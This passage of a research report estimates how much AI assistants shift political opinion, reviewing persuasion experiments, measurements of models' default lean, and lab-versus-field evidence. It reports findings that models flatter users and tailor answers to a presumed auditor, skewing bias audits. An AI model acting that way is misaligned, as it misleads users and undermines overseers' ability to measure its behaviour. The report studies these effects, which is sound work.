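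Earlier evidence on candidates agrees with the work on GPT-4o. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024), Trump supporters moved towards Joe Biden after debating with a language model, according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026). The result suggests that models can shift candidate preferences without being told to persuade, but it is less useful as a value of L for the next election, because that contest is over and the models are out of date. In their study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues cite the experiment and a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade*, as evidence that ordinary exchanges can shift political views.

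For an issue on which an assistant has a clear lean and most people don't have firm opinions, an L of 2 to 4 points fits these results. That is roughly a quarter to a half of the 8.3 points for a chatbot given a basic instruction to persuade.

Frantzi's and Shu's results for the default versions already include any advantage that ordinary assistants gain from seeming neutral, because participants were not warned that those versions might have an agenda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3.

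### Chatbots with a deliberate bias

Some experiments give the chatbot a political identity or a set of values without telling it to persuade. In a University of Washington study that Jillian Fisher and colleagues presented in July 2025, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to ChatGPT, according to GeekWire. The researchers either left the model neutral or told it to respond as a "radical left" Democrat or a "radical right" Republican.

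In one task, participants gave their opinions on four obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage and a 1900 law on importing plants and animals, before and after using the chatbot. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing $100 among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Both parties' supporters moved towards the side the chatbot was assigned. Democrats gave more to public safety after talking to the conservative version, and Republicans gave more to education after talking to the liberal one. Republicans did not move significantly further right, possibly because they had little room to do so.

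Participants who knew more about AI were influenced less, so Fisher suggested education as a protection. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe that protection as weak in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, and add that merely recognising the bias helped people little.

Wise and colleagues tested a subtler bias. Their 336 participants discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that gave everyone the same facts but framed them neutrally, in favour of cuts or in favour of increases. The framing alone shifted people's budget choices. Some went the opposite way. A third of conservatives resisted the version that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the version that favoured increases. These fractions are weak evidence of a backfire effect, because the researchers obtained them by reading through conversations and because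 178 of the 514 people they recruited didn't finish or didn't qualify.

Neither experiment can measure L for an ordinary assistant, because both compare a biased chatbot with a neutral one. If the "neutral" version already leans one way, both groups are exposed to that lean, so the difference between them doesn't include its effect. A forecaster can use such studies to estimate the effect of deliberately changing an assistant's bias, but needs a comparison group without the AI to measure the effect of the default version.

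### Measuring the default lean

The most common way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire and score its answers as if it were a human respondent. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a test in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. Newer measurements are designed to be closer to what users see.

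*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 multi-stage role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between +19 and +39. Grok averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero, and its scores varied far more across scenarios than those of most other models.

Human ratings give similar results. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. An answer leans toward whichever political side approves of it more. Every model except Grok leaned liberal on average, but on a few issues most models leaned conservative. A forecast that assumes a liberal lean on every issue will therefore get the direction wrong on some.

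A third approach is to examine the texts that assistants write for people. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election and checked whether at least half of a model's texts on an issue took the same stance. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek's on 38. Some propositions were left-wing and others right-wing, so the number a model supported doesn't indicate its ideology. The results do show that one model may take sides where another stays neutral.

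A political lean that shows up on a questionnaire may not appear in conversation, partly because a questionnaire forces a choice, while an open answer can set out both sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that questionnaire answers depend more on the prompt than on the model, and that models answer differently in open-ended settings.

Models may also adjust their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person behind a standard test prompt would prefer, and they chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the models' own answers only slightly to the right, while signs of the asker's party made a much larger difference. So part of the measured lean may be real, and part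 may be an adjustment to a presumed liberal researcher, which a conservative user would not encounter.

Users can also move a model's answers away from its defaults. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested models on 500 contested historical events and found that they gave much more revisionist accounts when the user pushed for them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that the views a model expresses can change as text builds up in a conversation. *PoliticsBench* found little drift. No model moved more than 8.5 points on its 200-point scale between the first and last stages, but its scenarios did not include a real user with opinions of their own.

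These scores can't be converted directly into L, because a model that scores +25 on a benchmark doesn't move its users by 25 points, or by any fixed fraction of that. The scores do help estimate the sign of L and how often there is a lean at all. If GPT's neutral texts in the Swedish test had no effect and its texts on the other 30 issues moved readers by 3 points, the average size of the effect across all 107 issues would be about 0.8 points. That is probably too low, since accurate history summaries with no explicit argument still seem to have shifted opinions in the Yale study. For an issue picked at random, a size of 1 to 3 points seems reasonable.

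### Agreement with the user

Assistants also tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Agreement could leave the average opinion where it is and still harden individuals. A simple model separates the two tendencies. Let x be how far a user starts from the midpoint of a 100-point scale, d the push from the default lean, and s the strength of agreement. The user then moves by

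d + s × x

and the average user moves by d plus s times the average of x.

If an assistant has no lean and an s of 0.1, users who start at 30 move to 28 and users who start at 70 move to 72. Nobody changes sides, but the gap between the camps grows from 40 to 44 points. If half of the users start on each side, the average stays at 50. If 70% start at 70 and 30% start at 30, the average rises from 58 to 58.8. Agreement therefore leaves the average unchanged only when opinion is evenly balanced, and otherwise moves it further towards the side that is already ahead.

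The evidence that ordinary assistants harden people's opinions is weak. In *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation of opinions grew by about 0.1 on the 0–10 scale after conversations with AI, whereas it had shrunk in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation but did not test it. The increase was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

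Frantzi and colleagues found movement in the opposite direction. The model given no stance had more effect on people who initially disagreed with its lean, which corresponds to an s of about −0.12. Two people who started 5 points apart on the 11-point scale would finish about 4.5 points apart after talking to it, compared with 5.1 after recording their own views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is also evidence against hardening. In its experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 could make attitudes weaker but not stronger.

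This happened even though Frantzi and colleagues classed 98% of the conversations without a stance as sycophantic. They counted praise and softened disagreement as sycophancy, as well as agreement, so a model could be classed as sycophantic while arguing against someone. They also found no link between sycophancy and opinion change across the three AI groups. But only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the estimate is imprecise, and the researchers did not control which conversations were sycophantic.

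*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) gives a better test of flattery because it assigned flattery at random. It varied both the slant and the tone of AI search results about ranked-choice voting. Slant strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

Present evidence supports setting s near zero, with either sign possible, when forecasting average opinion. Even a small s matters more when forecasting polarisation, because it applies to every user with an opinion, on every issue they raise.

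### One dominant assistant or several

Differences between assistants affect the forecast even if each one moves its own users by the same amount. Suppose 40% of adults use an assistant for politics, and every assistant moves its users 3 points toward its own lean on a scale where 100 is the most liberal position. Half of the users start at 30 and half at 70.

| Assistants in use | R × L | Gap between the two camps of users |
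|---|---|---|
| One, with a liberal lean | +1.2 points | 40 |
| Two of equal size with opposite leans, chosen without regard to politics | 0 | 40 |
| Two of equal size with opposite leans, each chosen by people who share its lean | 0 | 46 |
| Eight of equal size, seven liberal and one conservative, chosen without regard to politics | +0.9 points | 40 |

Each user moves 3 points in every row, but if people choose between opposing assistants and pick the ones that match their politics, their shifts cancel out in the average and the political camps move further apart.

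The row with eight assistants resembles the leans that *PoliticsBench* measured, though it exaggerates Grok's lean. Having many assistants reduces the shift by only a quarter if nearly all of them lean the same way. Real market shares could make the reduction larger or smaller. *DeliberationBench* gives some further support for treating assistants as alike, since its six models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views. But it had only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so it could easily have missed real differences.

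Assuming equal effects per user is also a simplification. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had it correct an economic misconception they held. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%. If half of a dominant assistant's users came to see it as biased against their party and the same reduction applied, its population shift would fall from 1.2 to about 1.0 points. The gap of 46 in the case where people choose assistants that share their lean is probably too large, because Frantzi's results suggest that users who already agree with an assistant change their opinions less.

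A market with one assistant is also more sensitive to a single company's decisions. If an update reversed that assistant's lean, R × L would swing from +1.2 to −1.2 points. If one of the seven liberal assistants in the market of eight reversed its lean, the total would fall only from 0.9 to 0.6.

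## Do survey effects hold outside the survey?

The values of L for persuasive chatbots and ordinary assistants all come from study participants. People who encounter the same arguments in ordinary life may react less, or occasionally more. The deflator, D, is the effect in ordinary life divided by L. If a conversation moves survey participants by 8 points and people who have it at home by 2, D is 0.25.

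The two effects should differ only in their setting. They should have the same outcome, comparison group and delay between message and question, and both should be averaged only over people who encountered the message. Real comparisons rarely meet all these conditions. Suppose a survey finds an effect of 8 points straight after a message, and a field experiment finds 0.5 points three weeks later among everyone on a mailing list. The raw ratio is about 0.06. But if only half of the people on the list opened the message, and half of the effect faded in three weeks, then 0.06 is the product of an R of 0.5, an A of 0.5 and a D of 0.25. A forecaster who used 0.06 as D and then also multiplied by R and A would get a forecast a quarter of the correct size.

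### Reasons for a gap

Inattention is the usual reason for expecting D to be well below 1, but how much it lowers D depends on whom R counts. If R counts only people who typed a political question and read the answer, it already excludes most inattentive people, so D can be much closer to 1 than it is for a campaign advertisement when R counts everyone whose television was on.

Forced exposure also includes people who would never have chosen the message. They may be easier to persuade, because the subject is new to them, or harder, because they dislike the source. Leaving them out can therefore raise or lower the average effect.

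Another common worry is that people who take surveys for money on online panels are not representative of the public. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) explain in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* that this matters only to the extent that effects vary between people. Suppose a message moves graduates by 4 points and everyone else by 12, and that graduates make up 60% of a panel but 35% of the population. The average effect is 7.2 points in the panel and 9.2 in the population. In this example, the panel underestimates the population effect by only about a fifth, even though the effect is three times as large in one group as in the other.

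Real differences tend to be smaller than that. Coppock and colleagues examined 27 pairs of studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on a national sample and a convenience sample, and mostly found similar effects across groups. Coppock reached much the same conclusion from 15 replications in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*. On political persuasion, Druckman cites Coppock's finding that people of different parties, ages, education levels and races often change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount.

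There are exceptions. For example, reweighting the minimum-wage sample cut the estimated effect of one campaign video by about 40%. Comparing two survey samples also can't reveal a trait that both share, such as a willingness to sit through a study. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts of chats with Prolific participants and with people recruited through ads on Meta's platforms, and concluded that the Prolific participants were probably more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the typical American. That would put D below 1 even if the panel matched the country on age, education and party.

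Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for one side for ten minutes can easily guess the study's purpose. If such participants give the answers they think the researchers want, L is too high.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected. This didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found slightly more reason for concern. They gave people mild hints about the expected result in 11 standard tasks, and opposite hints produced answers about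 0.13 standard deviations apart. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is a difference of about 4 points, or perhaps 2 points from a hint in one direction. An error of that size is small in most settings, but it would be about a quarter of the 8.3-point effect of a chatbot with a basic instruction to persuade.

Demand effects can't easily explain everything the AI experiments found. The chatbot arguing for college tuition still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later, when participants had less reason to remember what the researchers wanted. In the petition experiments, people gave their real names and email addresses.

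Most surveys measure opinion within minutes of the message, while field experiments usually measure it days or weeks later. Since A already accounts for fading, raw field results are a poor guide to D unless the survey has a follow-up after a similar delay.

Earlier exposure to the arguments, which researchers call pretreatment, lowers L. It can make a forecast too high or too low, depending on whether the survey participants had heard less or more of the arguments than the people in the forecast will have. If researchers test an obscure issue in spring and it dominates the news by autumn, their L will be too high for autumn voters. If they test a familiar issue and a forecaster applies the result to a new one, L will probably be too low.

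The evidence is less clear on how much strong attitudes protect people from persuasion. Druckman describes experiments on campaign finance reform in which people with strong attitudes were significantly less open to persuasion. He also cites work on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in which messages persuaded people regardless of how important or extreme their attitudes were.

### Matched comparisons

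Psychologists discussed this problem long before online panels existed. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, Hovland (1959) observed that experiments often changed the minds of a third to a half of their audience, while surveys of election campaigns found that only about one voter in twenty changed sides. He thought both results could be right because the studies differed in design. Experimenters typically delivered a single message to a captive audience, chose issues on which opinion could shift and asked their questions soon afterwards. Survey researchers studied whole campaigns on subjects people cared about, and those campaigns mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

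Only part of that explanation concerns D. The choice of issue affects L, the delay affects A, and campaigns' tendency to reach mostly their own supporters affects both R and the kind of people D applies to. A forecaster who treated the whole difference between "a third to a half" and "one in twenty" as a deflator would get a D of 0.10 to 0.15, and would then count several of these factors again in L, A and R.

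Barabas and Jerit matched the message more closely, using two US government announcements. In April 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, warned about its finances, and news reports explained that its trust fund would run out long before Social Security's. In October 2008, the immigration service introduced a new citizenship test. Each announcement led to about 50 news stories over five weeks. Shortly before each announcement, the researchers gave some survey participants a short passage with the same basic facts.

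They then looked at people who were likely to have seen the real coverage. In two of the three surveys, these were people whose main news source had reported the facts. The third, by Knowledge Networks, had no question about news sources, so the researchers used a college degree as a rough substitute. The table gives the change among these people minus the change among everyone else, in percentage points of people giving a particular answer. Belief changes are in the direction expected from the passage.

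| Outcome | Survey passage | Real news, people likely to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows Medicare's fund runs out first (Polimetrix survey) | 15 | 13 |
| Knows Medicare's fund runs out first (Knowledge Networks survey) | 22 | 9 |
| Knows about the new citizenship test | 15 | 11 |
| Believes Medicare is in crisis | 11 | 8 |
| Has no confidence in future Medicare benefits | 4 | −6 |
| Does not expect immigrants to take jobs | 6 | 2 |

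On average, the passage raised knowledge by 17 pp and the news raised it by 11 pp, a ratio of about 0.6. The passage shifted beliefs by 7 pp and the news by 1 pp, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 depending on rounding. People seem to have learned the fact from the news but concluded little from it. In the Medicare surveys, the passage also strengthened the link between believing in a crisis and wanting to make Medicare more like private insurance, but the announcement did not. Answering questions about Medicare straight after reading about it may lead people to work out implications they would otherwise never think about.

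The ratio for beliefs is very imprecise, though. If the three comparisons are treated as independent, the real news could have changed beliefs by anywhere from about −6 to +9 percentage points, which is consistent with a ratio of either 0 or 1. Barabas and Jerit calculate a 17% chance that all three comparisons would fail to detect a belief effect as large as the survey's. Even for knowledge, the difference between survey and news was only marginally significant.

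These ratios are also imperfect deflators, because someone whose main newspaper carried the Medicare story may not have read it. The 0.6 and the 0.1 to 0.2 therefore partly reflect non-exposure and are probably too low for people who did read it. Across everyone in the comparison groups, the share giving the right answer about Medicare barely changed, going from 47% to 45% in one survey and from 35% to 38% in the other.

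Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, tested the same newspaper stories in a laboratory and in the field at the same time. They randomly split 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida's capital, inviting half to the laboratory and assigning half to the field experiment. The 417 people who came to the laboratory received $30. A random half of them read four stories, mostly critical, about Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut public-sector jobs and benefits, and then answered questions. In the field experiment, half of the 6,000 households got a free Sunday subscription to the local paper, which carried those stories over two weekends. All 6,000 then received a questionnaire by post, and 1,135 returned it.

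Six of the 17 outcomes changed significantly in the laboratory but not in the field, and one changed significantly only in the field. Approval of the governor fell by 9 pp among people who read the stories in the laboratory and rose by 1 pp among those who got the free paper. Support for property and business tax cuts fell by 13 pp and 3 pp.

On the eight questions whose topics appeared in at least three of the four stories, the laboratory effects average about 8 percentage points and the field effects, counted in the same direction, about 0.5. The ratio is roughly 0.06, although 0.3 is also within the margins of error. The field average includes households that never opened the paper or skipped the politics. If a third of all the households read the stories, the ratio for readers would be nearer 0.2, and correcting for the delay would raise it further.

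Delay seems to explain some of the gap. Jerit and colleagues looked separately at the 448 people who returned their questionnaires early, during the week of the laboratory sessions. With only these people in the field group, three of the four significant differences between the laboratory and field effects were no longer significant, though part of the reason may be that 448 people give a less precise estimate than 1,135. Across all 17 outcomes, the correlation between laboratory and field effects rose from 0.21 to 0.43 among the early returners. This is better evidence that delay matters, but people chose when to post the questionnaire, and a correlation based on 17 outcomes is imprecise.

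The gap was widest on questions that closely matched the stories. Jerit and colleagues note that participants can guess a study's purpose most easily on such questions, which suggests a demand effect. A genuine effect in the laboratory would produce the same pattern, since the stories could hardly change opinions on subjects they didn't mention. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the direct tests of demand effects make the second more likely.

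### Agreement on order and agreement on size

Reviews of many such comparisons are more favourable. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, collected 21 pairs of effects from 12 sets of laboratory and field experiments. The rank correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the treatments ranked in exactly the same order in both settings.

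Random error makes two sets of results look less alike than they are, so the article also reported an ordinary correlation of 0.80, corrected for this noise. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* lowers it to 0.73, after David Broockman noticed that the calculation had mistakenly squared a quantity. The new figure matches the rank correlation only by coincidence, and the article's main conclusion stands.

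Gregory Mitchell, a social psychologist, compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 earlier reviews. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, agreement was high overall but varied widely between branches of psychology, and was much higher in workplace research than in the others. *The Psychologist* reports that the overall correlation was 0.71, but that effect sizes often differed greatly between the lab and the field.

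These correlations are compatible with a small deflator. If three messages have effects of 4, 8 and 12 points in a survey and 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 points in ordinary life, the correlation is 1 and D is 0.1. A correlation of about 0.7 is reasonable support for using surveys to decide which of two messages is stronger, but it doesn't show how far to shrink either effect.

The support is also weaker for politics than for behaviour in general. Most of Coppock and Green's 12 sources concern subjects such as splitting restaurant bills, giving to charity and taking bribes. Only two deal with political media, and one of them is the Tallahassee experiment. Coppock and Green warn that the correlation may partly reflect which comparisons researchers chose to make and which results to publish.

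### Campaigns and canvassers

Field experiments without a matching survey can't supply a value of D, but they show whether a forecast is plausible. The best-known result comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), which combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones on methods such as mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election was zero.

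There were exceptions. Campaigns that contacted people long before election day did persuade them when the effect was measured immediately, but it had faded by the time people voted. Campaigns also had some success in primaries and ballot measures, where a party label doesn't tell voters which side to take.

The zero is consistent with a D above zero, because survey experiments also find very small effects on presidential votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was about 0.7 pp, even though everyone in the treatment groups was given an advertisement to watch. If D were 0.5, one viewing in ordinary life would have an effect of 0.35 pp, before any fading. A field experiment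 would need a very large sample to distinguish that from zero.

So most of the difference between a 13 pp effect on college tuition and a zero effect on presidential votes probably comes from L rather than D. People have a strong reason to stick with their party's candidate, though Druckman points out that researchers disagree about what it is. Voters may be protecting their party identity, or they may be trying to judge accurately and already agree with their party on most issues. Either way, dividing a field effect on votes by a survey effect on policy attitudes does not give a usable deflator.

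Evidence from television advertising suggests that the finding of zero effect is also partly due to persuasion fading before it is measured. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with a campaign for governor to randomize when and how heavily its advertisements ran in different media markets. About 1,000 voters a day answered a short telephone poll. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences while they were running, but the effect soon disappeared. A survey taken a month later would have found almost no effect, even though people had reacted to advertisements they saw at home without being paid to watch.

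Advertising can still affect election results. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which therefore received different numbers of advertisements. When one side's advantage in advertising grew by one standard deviation, its lead in votes grew by about half a percentage point. This seems to be mostly because the advertising changed which party's supporters turned out. That fits the finding that chatbots got more signatures from people who already supported a petition.

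The main evidence that persuasion in the field can last comes from doorstep conversations. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla had canvassers in Miami talk to voters for about ten minutes, encouraging them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Other canvassers talked to a comparison group about recycling. Both groups included only people who had opened the door, so the result is the effect per conversation, undiluted by people the canvassers failed to reach. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the reduction lasted at least three months.

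This success depended on more than conversation. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020) later compared two kinds of visit about unauthorised immigrants, in experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations and lasted at least four months. That is about 2 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 to 30.

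The comparison with AI is closer than it first appears, because Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on the training materials from this canvassing research. Their chatbot still had an effect of about 5 points out of 100 after five weeks. The canvassers' effect was 2 points, which gives a ratio of 0.4, but it was measured later, with different questions, and came from conversations with a person at the door. The ratio is therefore only a rough sign that a D of 0.4 for conversations is believable. The failure of arguments alone is a reason for more caution about results from chatbots that persuade by piling up facts, since paid participants may put up with this more patiently than people at home.

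### Media that people choose

People watch Fox News without being paid to, and most of its viewers watch it repeatedly, so watching it resembles everyday use of an assistant more than a doorstep visit does. The channel began in October 1996, and over the next four years some local cable companies carried it while others did not. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this accidental difference to compare voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained the channel.

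That is a shift across the whole population. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the channel's persuasion rate, which is the share of viewers not already voting Republican whom it won over. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 28%, depending on how they measured the audience.

A hypothetical example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose the shift is 0.5 pp and half of the voters would have voted Republican anyway. If the channel added 5% of voters to its audience, it moved those viewers by 10 pp, and the persuasion rate is 20%. If it added 20%, because anyone who watched occasionally counts as a viewer, it moved them by 2.5 pp, and the rate is 5%. A forecaster can use either rate, as long as R counts viewers the same way.

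A persuasion rate also differs from D because it describes the result of months or years of viewing. In the identity's terms, it combines L, D, A and C, and no survey measured the effect of a single broadcast at the time. The Fox News evidence does show that a slanted source can change votes in ordinary life, in a country where campaign contact appears to change almost none. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) confirmed this with a different method. Channels with low numbers attract more viewers, and cable companies gave Fox News different numbers in different places. Watching 2.5 more minutes a week because of the channel's number raised the Republican vote share by an estimated 0.3 percentage points.

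Experiments on social media feeds allow random assignment in a similarly natural setting, because people keep using their own accounts as they please. The largest of these experiments found very little effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. This changed what the users saw, but after three months their political attitudes had not changed significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

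More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or less content that expressed hostility to the other party changed how warmly they felt towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale after ten days. The effect came from rearranging posts already available to these users, who scrolled through their feeds at their own speed.

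In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way did not shift back. A likely reason, the researchers found, is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

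This weakens the earlier Facebook results as evidence that feeds have no influence. Turning off an algorithm shows what happens when it stops, but by then people may have absorbed its effects or built them into their habits. An experiment that asked regular users of an AI assistant to give it up for a month would have the same problem. If their opinions didn't change, the assistant might have had either no influence or a lasting one.

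### A range for the deflator

For messages that people don't choose, such as advertisements or a story somewhere in the newspaper, a D of 0.05 to 0.3 fits the evidence on opinions. The Tallahassee experiment gives about 0.06, or about 0.2 with a guessed adjustment for people who didn't read the stories. The news about Medicare and citizenship gives 0.1 to 0.2 for beliefs, but these estimates are very imprecise. Experts surveyed by Chen and colleagues about YouTube advertisements gave a median of 14%. Factual knowledge seems to need a much smaller discount, with a D of about 0.6.

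An advertising deflator probably doesn't suit a conversation that the user started. Most of the advertising discount accounts for people who aren't paying attention, but someone who asks a question and reads the reply is paying attention. If R counts only such people, the remaining discount is mainly for differences between panels and the public, and for participants' wish to please researchers (demand effects). The reweighted minimum-wage result suggests that panel makeup could lower D to about 0.6. If demand effects account for as much as a quarter of L, the two together lower D to about 0.45.

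Other differences could lower D further. Survey participants discuss a topic the researchers chose, often for many turns, while a person at home may ask one practical question and leave after the first paragraph of the answer. People who ask about an issue unprompted may also have stronger views on it than the average participant. But D could exceed 1 for users who are deciding how to vote, because they have a use for the answer and may trust an assistant that has been helpful for months more than participants trust an unfamiliar chatbot.

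For conversations that users start, a range of 0.3 to 1 for D seems reasonable, with 0.5 as a middle value. This range rests on judgement much more than the one for advertising does, and it assumes that the conversation is about as long as the one in the survey. For shorter exchanges, a forecaster has to reduce either D or the dose in A, but not both. With an L of 8.3 points, a D of 0.14 gives an immediate effect of about 1.2 points per person reached, while a D of 0.5 gives about 4.2. An ordinary assistant might produce an L of about 3 points on an issue where it has a clear lean, and the same two values of D then give 0.4 and 1.5 points.

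## How many people AI reaches with political content

Survey figures that could serve as R, the share of the population that encounters the relevant AI content, range from about 3% to 49% for American adults, depending on what counts as encountering it. That range is wider than the one for the deflator, so the choice of R can change a forecast more than any refinement of the survey effect.

Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach explains most of the difference between influential content and the rest. Content with a large audience often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average ones. A message of average persuasiveness with a huge audience will therefore usually have more total influence than a very persuasive one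 with an average audience.

Suppose a country has 200 million adults. One message reaches 2 million people and moves them by 4 points on a 100-point scale, which shifts average opinion by 0.04 points. A more persuasive message moves people by 8 points but reaches only 100,000, so it shifts average opinion by 0.004 points. To match the first message without reaching more people, it would have to move each person by 80 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 20.

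R and L have equal weight in the identity, since doubling either one doubles the result. Tappin's point is that R varies more. Logarithms show how much this matters, because they turn the product into a sum:

log(R × L) = log R + log L

If reach varies by a factor of 100 between messages and persuasiveness by a factor of 3, their base-10 logarithms span about 2 and 0.5. If reach and persuasiveness are also unrelated and have similarly shaped distributions, reach accounts for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of total influence.

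A factor of 3 is a high estimate for chatbots. The most persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' second experiment had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive, and the fact-heavy prompt in the 707-issue experiments had just over a quarter more effect than the basic prompt.

The argument is weaker when the messages come in different formats. In Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, the chatbot's effect was only 1.5 times the campaign video's. But in ordinary life, a conversation that someone chose to have might keep half of the effect measured in a survey, while an online advertisement might keep between 1% and 14%. One conversation would then have as much effect as 5 to 75 viewings of the advertisement, so a forecaster can't compare the two by counting people reached.

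It also applies less well to an assistant that already has a very large audience. If half of all adults use chatbots, reach can at most double. But the company that runs the assistant can change its default lean in a single update, and raising L from 0.5 to 3 points would multiply the population shift by six. The main uncertainty for a popular assistant may therefore be the size and sign of L, whereas for a new campaign chatbot with no users it is R.

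Political content from an AI can reach people by two routes. A campaign has to get voters' attention before its chatbot can persuade them, while people who already use an AI assistant can ask it about politics on their own initiative.

### People who ask an assistant

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, compare candidates for governor and check viral claims. Minor races matter for a forecast because voters know less about the candidates and L is probably larger than in a presidential election.

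Companies can measure what share of their assistants' conversations concern politics, and it is small. Anthropic reported in *Elections and AI in 2024* that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US election. But the share of people reached also depends on how those conversations are distributed among users. Suppose every user has 150 conversations in the month before an election and 1% of all conversations concern it. If those conversations are spread randomly among users, about 78% of users will have at least one. If a tenth of users have all of them, R among users is 10%. Surveys are therefore a better source for R.

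The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 49% of U.S. adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them every day (*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). In the same survey, 13% used them to get news (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). When Pew asked in August 2025 how often people got news from chatbots, 2% answered often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely (*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*).

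*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults. Among those users, about three-quarters wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

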